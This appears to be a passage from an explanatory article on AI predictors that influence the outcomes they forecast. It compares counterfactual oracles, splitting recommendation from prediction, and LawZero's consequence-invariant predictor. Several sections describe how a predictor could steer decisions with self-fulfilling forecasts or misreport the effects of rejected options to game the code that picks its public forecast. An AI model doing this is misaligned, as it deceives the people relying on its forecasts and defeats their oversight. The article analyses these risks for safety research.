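- The model's predictions depend on the features in a more complicated way than the outcomes do.
- The model gives only a few distinct predictions, so people just above and just below a cut-off have nearly the same features but different predictions.

The analyst must also know which prediction each person received, and developers do not always record this. A bank that scores thousands of applicants can meet these conditions, but they are much harder to meet for a published forecast of a national recession, because there is only one event and everyone reads the same number. A developer could train a second model to estimate what would have happened without the forecast, but that model would need the same kind of data.

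### Three remedies with no rival

Three other proposals avoid rewarding predictors for influencing outcomes, without making them compete. A counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. A division of labour uses one model to recommend an action and another to predict its outcome. Consequence-invariant training tries to produce a predictor with no incentive to choose forecasts for their effects. The table shows the output each would give the intensive care unit for the patient described above.

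| Remedy | What the unit learns | Extra care? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 90% risk if nobody reads the forecast | Yes | The unit must sometimes work without the forecast |
| Recommender and predictor | Extra care is best, with a 20% risk | Yes | Someone must rate the outcomes |
| Consequence-invariant predictor, one public forecast | 70% risk | No | The predictor must have no goal of its own |
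| Consequence-invariant predictor, one question per treatment | 90% risk without extra care, 20% with it | Yes | The predictor must have no goal of its own, and past data must show what the care does |

### Forecasting a world where nobody reads the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual oracle in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). After the oracle writes a forecast, a random device may erase it before anyone reads it. If the forecast is erased, the trainer later scores it against the outcome. If people read the forecast, the oracle receives no score for it.

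Let ε be the probability of erasure and q₀ the chance of the event when nobody reads the forecast. The oracle's expected reward for a forecast p is

ε × s(p, q₀).

Since nobody reads the scored forecasts, p cannot affect q₀. Under a strictly proper score, even a model that compares all its possible forecasts by expected reward then does best by forecasting honestly.

The 2023 proposal for zero-sum training noted that a counterfactual forecast is a special case of a conditional one, where the action is to ignore the forecast. A single predictor can be trusted with it because a random device decides when to ignore the forecast and test it, regardless of its content. Chen and colleagues' method for a single predictor also uses a random draw, but their decision maker has to read a warning about an action and then possibly take that action anyway. With a counterfactual forecast, the device acts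 before anyone has read anything, so the predictor has no reason to doubt that the test will go ahead.

The main drawback is that the tests can harm patients. Suppose the unit treats 10,000 patients of this type, gives extra care only when a forecast calls for it, and erases 1% of the forecasts. Then 100 patients miss the extra care, and about 90 of them die instead of 20. Scoring those 100 forecasts therefore causes about 70 extra deaths. The tests do negligible harm when little depends on the forecast, but in those cases the forecast also has little influence to worry about.

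A counterfactual forecast can also mislead people who take it at face value. The oracle in the example reports a 90% risk, but extra care then lowers the patient's risk to 20%. The forecast is a good reason to act but does not show which action would help. If the unit had several possible treatments, it would need a forecast for each.

Erasing the forecast doesn't always remove the model's influence. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a bank's customers may change their financial behaviour because they know the bank uses a predictive model, whether or not the bank erases a particular forecast. The unit might also replace an erased forecast by querying a second copy of the same model. The first copy's score would then depend on how people reacted to the second copy's forecast. If the first copy predicted that the second would choose its forecast in the same way, it might again choose one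 that made the outcome easier to predict.

### One model to recommend, another to predict

When the zero-sum proposal first appeared, Oesterheld suggested dividing the work between two models. The first recommends an action, and the second forecasts the outcome given that recommendation. The decision maker takes the recommended action, then rewards the first model in proportion to how good the outcome is and the second for accuracy. The second model cannot influence which action is taken because the first has already chosen it.

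This method works even when the models have different information, a case where the zero-sum proofs fail. In the earlier example, a doctor consulted two predictors about a new treatment, and each had its own test results. The zero-sum score led the doctor to use the new treatment when the tests disagreed, although the standard treatment was slightly better in that case.

Now suppose the first model sees one test and recommends a treatment, while the second sees the other test and makes the forecast. The first model gains by recommending the new treatment only when its test is favourable. The overall success rate is then 57.0%, compared with 56.6% under the zero-sum reports and 57.4% for a doctor who saw both tests. The second model can infer the first model's test result from the recommendation, so its forecast reflects both tests.

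However, the doctor can't act on that forecast. If the first test was favourable and the second unfavourable, the first model recommends the new treatment and the second correctly forecasts a 50% chance of success. The doctor would then prefer to switch to the standard treatment, which has a 52% chance. But if the second model predicted this switch, it would again have an incentive to steer the doctor's choice through its forecast. The same problem arises if the second model gives forecasts for every action before the first makes its recommendation. Oesterheld acknowledged that the second model might then have an incentive to mislead the first.

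Hudson replied that, unlike the division of labour, the zero-sum score does not require anyone to specify the decision maker's utility function. Hudson argued that if people could specify it properly, they could skip the predictors and train an AI to maximise it. Oesterheld answered that, as with decision scoring rules, a person only has to rate the one outcome that occurs.

Oesterheld also described a version with a single predictor. The decision maker reads a forecast for every action, chooses one, and scores the predicted utility of that action against the utility obtained. A predictor without information about the decision maker's preferences would have to give honest forecasts for all the actions, since the decision maker might take any of them.

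Oesterheld has the stronger argument about specifying utility, but the payment still gives the recommender a stake in people's ratings, as any reward for good outcomes does. Zero-sum predictors don't have that stake, although they still have to model what people want. Oesterheld's example is a choice between two flavours of ice cream and a meal of mud. A predictor will put little effort into forecasting how the mud would taste because it expects nobody to choose it.

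After talking to Treutlein, Oesterheld conceded that the zero-sum score has one clear advantage. It works for any consistent ranking of outcome distributions, while the division of labour works only for a decision maker who maximises expected utility. For example, a doctor who rules out every treatment with more than a 1% chance of killing the patient, then chooses the one most likely to succeed, is not maximising expected utility, so only the zero-sum score would work for them.

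| Treatment | Chance of success | Chance of death |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.9% |
| B | 70% | 1.1% |
| C | 40% | 0.1% |

The doctor wants treatment A. Suppose the recommender receives one unit for a success and loses D units for a death. It prefers A to B only if D is above 50 and A to C only if D is below 25, so no value of D leads it to recommend A. With the zero-sum score, the doctor reads the forecasts and applies the rule directly. Oesterheld did not consider this advantage very important, because he finds expected utility much more plausible than the alternatives. But limits on the chance of disaster are common in medicine and engineering, so the advantage may matter more in practice than he suggests.

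### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The most ambitious of the three remedies comes from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that would answer each question with the probability an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give after seeing a fixed set of data. The predictor is trained to give this probability, and the paper calls a predictor honest if it aims at that target without regard to the effects of its answers.

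Before training, a separate process would label the data to distinguish facts from claims. A measurement counts as a fact, but most text counts only as evidence that somebody said something. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society made a claim about gravity, and the predictor would have to estimate whether the claim was true. Bengio and colleagues hope this will teach the predictor to explain people's statements without imitating their goals.

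Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that the loss, the update rule and the choice of saved version must never favour a predictor because of what its forecasts would cause after release. Developers may add later events to the data for a new training run, but they may not use them to reward the current predictor. This rules out choosing the version that is most accurate after release, a choice that could reintroduce performative bias into a model trained with a stop-gradient.

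The predictor still has to understand its own influence. Bengio and colleagues would train it to answer questions such as "How likely is the event if we publish a forecast of 82%?", and they suggest including small artificial situations in the data where forecasts affect outcomes. In the first worked example, the honest answer to that question is 71%. Ordinary program code outside the predictor would then search for a forecast q that satisfies

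q = the predicted chance of the event if q is published,

and would find 60%.

In this arrangement, the predictor only estimates what each forecast would lead to, and the code chooses which one to publish by rules that people can inspect. A lone predictor does both tasks. In the bank run example, the code could choose 10% from the three accurate forecasts because publishing it would do the least harm. Under the zero-sum score, a predictor makes that choice, and the score doesn't reward it for keeping the bank safe.

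If no forecast is accurate once published, the code chooses the one that comes closest. For the intensive care unit, that is 70%, as in the sequential setup. The system also has a guardrail that withholds a forecast if the predictor estimates that publishing it would raise the chance of a specified harm too much compared with publishing nothing. The guardrail would not help this patient, who would get no extra care whether or not the forecast was published. To save the patient, the unit has to ask about each treatment separately.

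### What consequence-invariance guarantees

Bengio and colleagues formalise the idea using a hypothetical exchange of possible futures that were equally likely beforehand, with the past left unchanged. A consequence-invariant training process would treat a predictor and its exchanged counterpart alike, so it could not favour one future over the one it was exchanged with.

The paper illustrates this with a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. People publish the predicted chance of a step to the right, and any forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling. A predictor could therefore push the counter towards +10 by forecasting 75% whenever it is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. A predictor that satisfied the symmetry condition could not do this. If it forecast 75% at −5, it would have to forecast 25% at +5, which would push the counter away from +10. The paper acknowledges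 that such a predictor could still push the counter towards zero from both sides, because zero is its own mirror image. The paper requires the symmetry only of the training process, since a partly trained predictor will almost certainly make uneven errors.

The main theorem concerns such imperfect predictors. It groups them into bands with similar training loss and states that

chance of obtaining a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

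R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the value of the result depends on whether C and R are small.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor screens a chatbot's messages, and harming 100 users requires it to misjudge 100 messages for each of them. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. This calculation is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In practice the errors may not be independent, because a single learned rule can produce thousands of related errors. For example, a predictor might learn to give whichever forecast would prove most accurate after people reacted to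 it. It would then make coordinated errors wherever its forecasts had influence.

C should be small because training doesn't reward harmful consequences, so it could increase the share of dangerous predictors only by accident. This is plausible, but nobody can calculate C or R in practice. The paper suggests searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Such a search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim.

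The theorem also leaves out many of the errors that concern Hudson. It covers harms that need large or coordinated errors, while performative bias may show up as a modest exaggeration in one forecast. It also assumes that the ideal Bayesian answers would be safe to use behind the guardrail. The case for accuracy separately assumes, among other things, that the data are informative enough, that the same causal laws hold in the past and the future, and that training gets close to the ideal answers.

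The paper reports no experiments, and LawZero appears to have published none on this proposal as of October 2026. The process for labelling the data exists only as a list of requirements. Developers could not simply adapt their existing language models, because the predictor would not start from one. The paper does suggest that fine-tuning an existing model could provide early evidence.

### Whether a predictor will come to pursue accuracy

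The choice between LawZero's remedy and Hudson's depends largely on whether training will produce a predictor that pursues accuracy as a goal. Hudson allows for this possibility and designs a score that would be safe to pursue, while LawZero tries to prevent the goal from forming.

Their rules deal well with some of the ways Hudson expects performative bias to arise. Developers could no longer select models whose influence happened to help them. The rules also apply to training methods that do not use gradients, which Hudson lists as another possible source. They are less reassuring about a model that learns from historical data to aim for a good score and keeps that aim after release. Such a model makes the same forecasts as an honest one when the outcomes are already settled. The two would differ on questions about the effects of publishing a forecast, and the intended loss would penalize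 dishonesty there. But computing the ideal answers exactly is usually infeasible, and the paper specifies what the loss must achieve without giving a complete one.

A predictor with such a goal could also exploit the code that chooses its public forecasts. The code publishes only one of the candidate forecasts, so nobody observes what would have happened if it had published another. The predictor could influence the choice by misreporting what would follow the other forecasts, just as a lone predictor can steer a decision by misreporting what rejected actions would lead to. Consequence-invariant training doesn't reward this, but if the predictor had acquired the goal anyway, nothing in this arrangement would make honest forecasting the best way to achieve it.

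When the zero-sum proposal appeared in 2023, one reader doubted that a model would optimise its training objective so deeply. One of the proposal's authors replied that they found this, or something close to it, somewhat more plausible than the reader did. The proposal also argued that accuracy is one of the easiest goals to instil correctly because it is simple. If so, that is a reason not to rely on the goal never forming, since a model could also acquire a simple goal by accident.

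Developers could not apply both remedies in full. Hudson's live training scores forecasts on the results of decisions those forecasts influenced, and LawZero's rules forbid feeding such results back into the same training run. Training on recorded decisions would avoid the conflict, but training against an identical copy would then make a difference only if the model adopted its training score as a goal.
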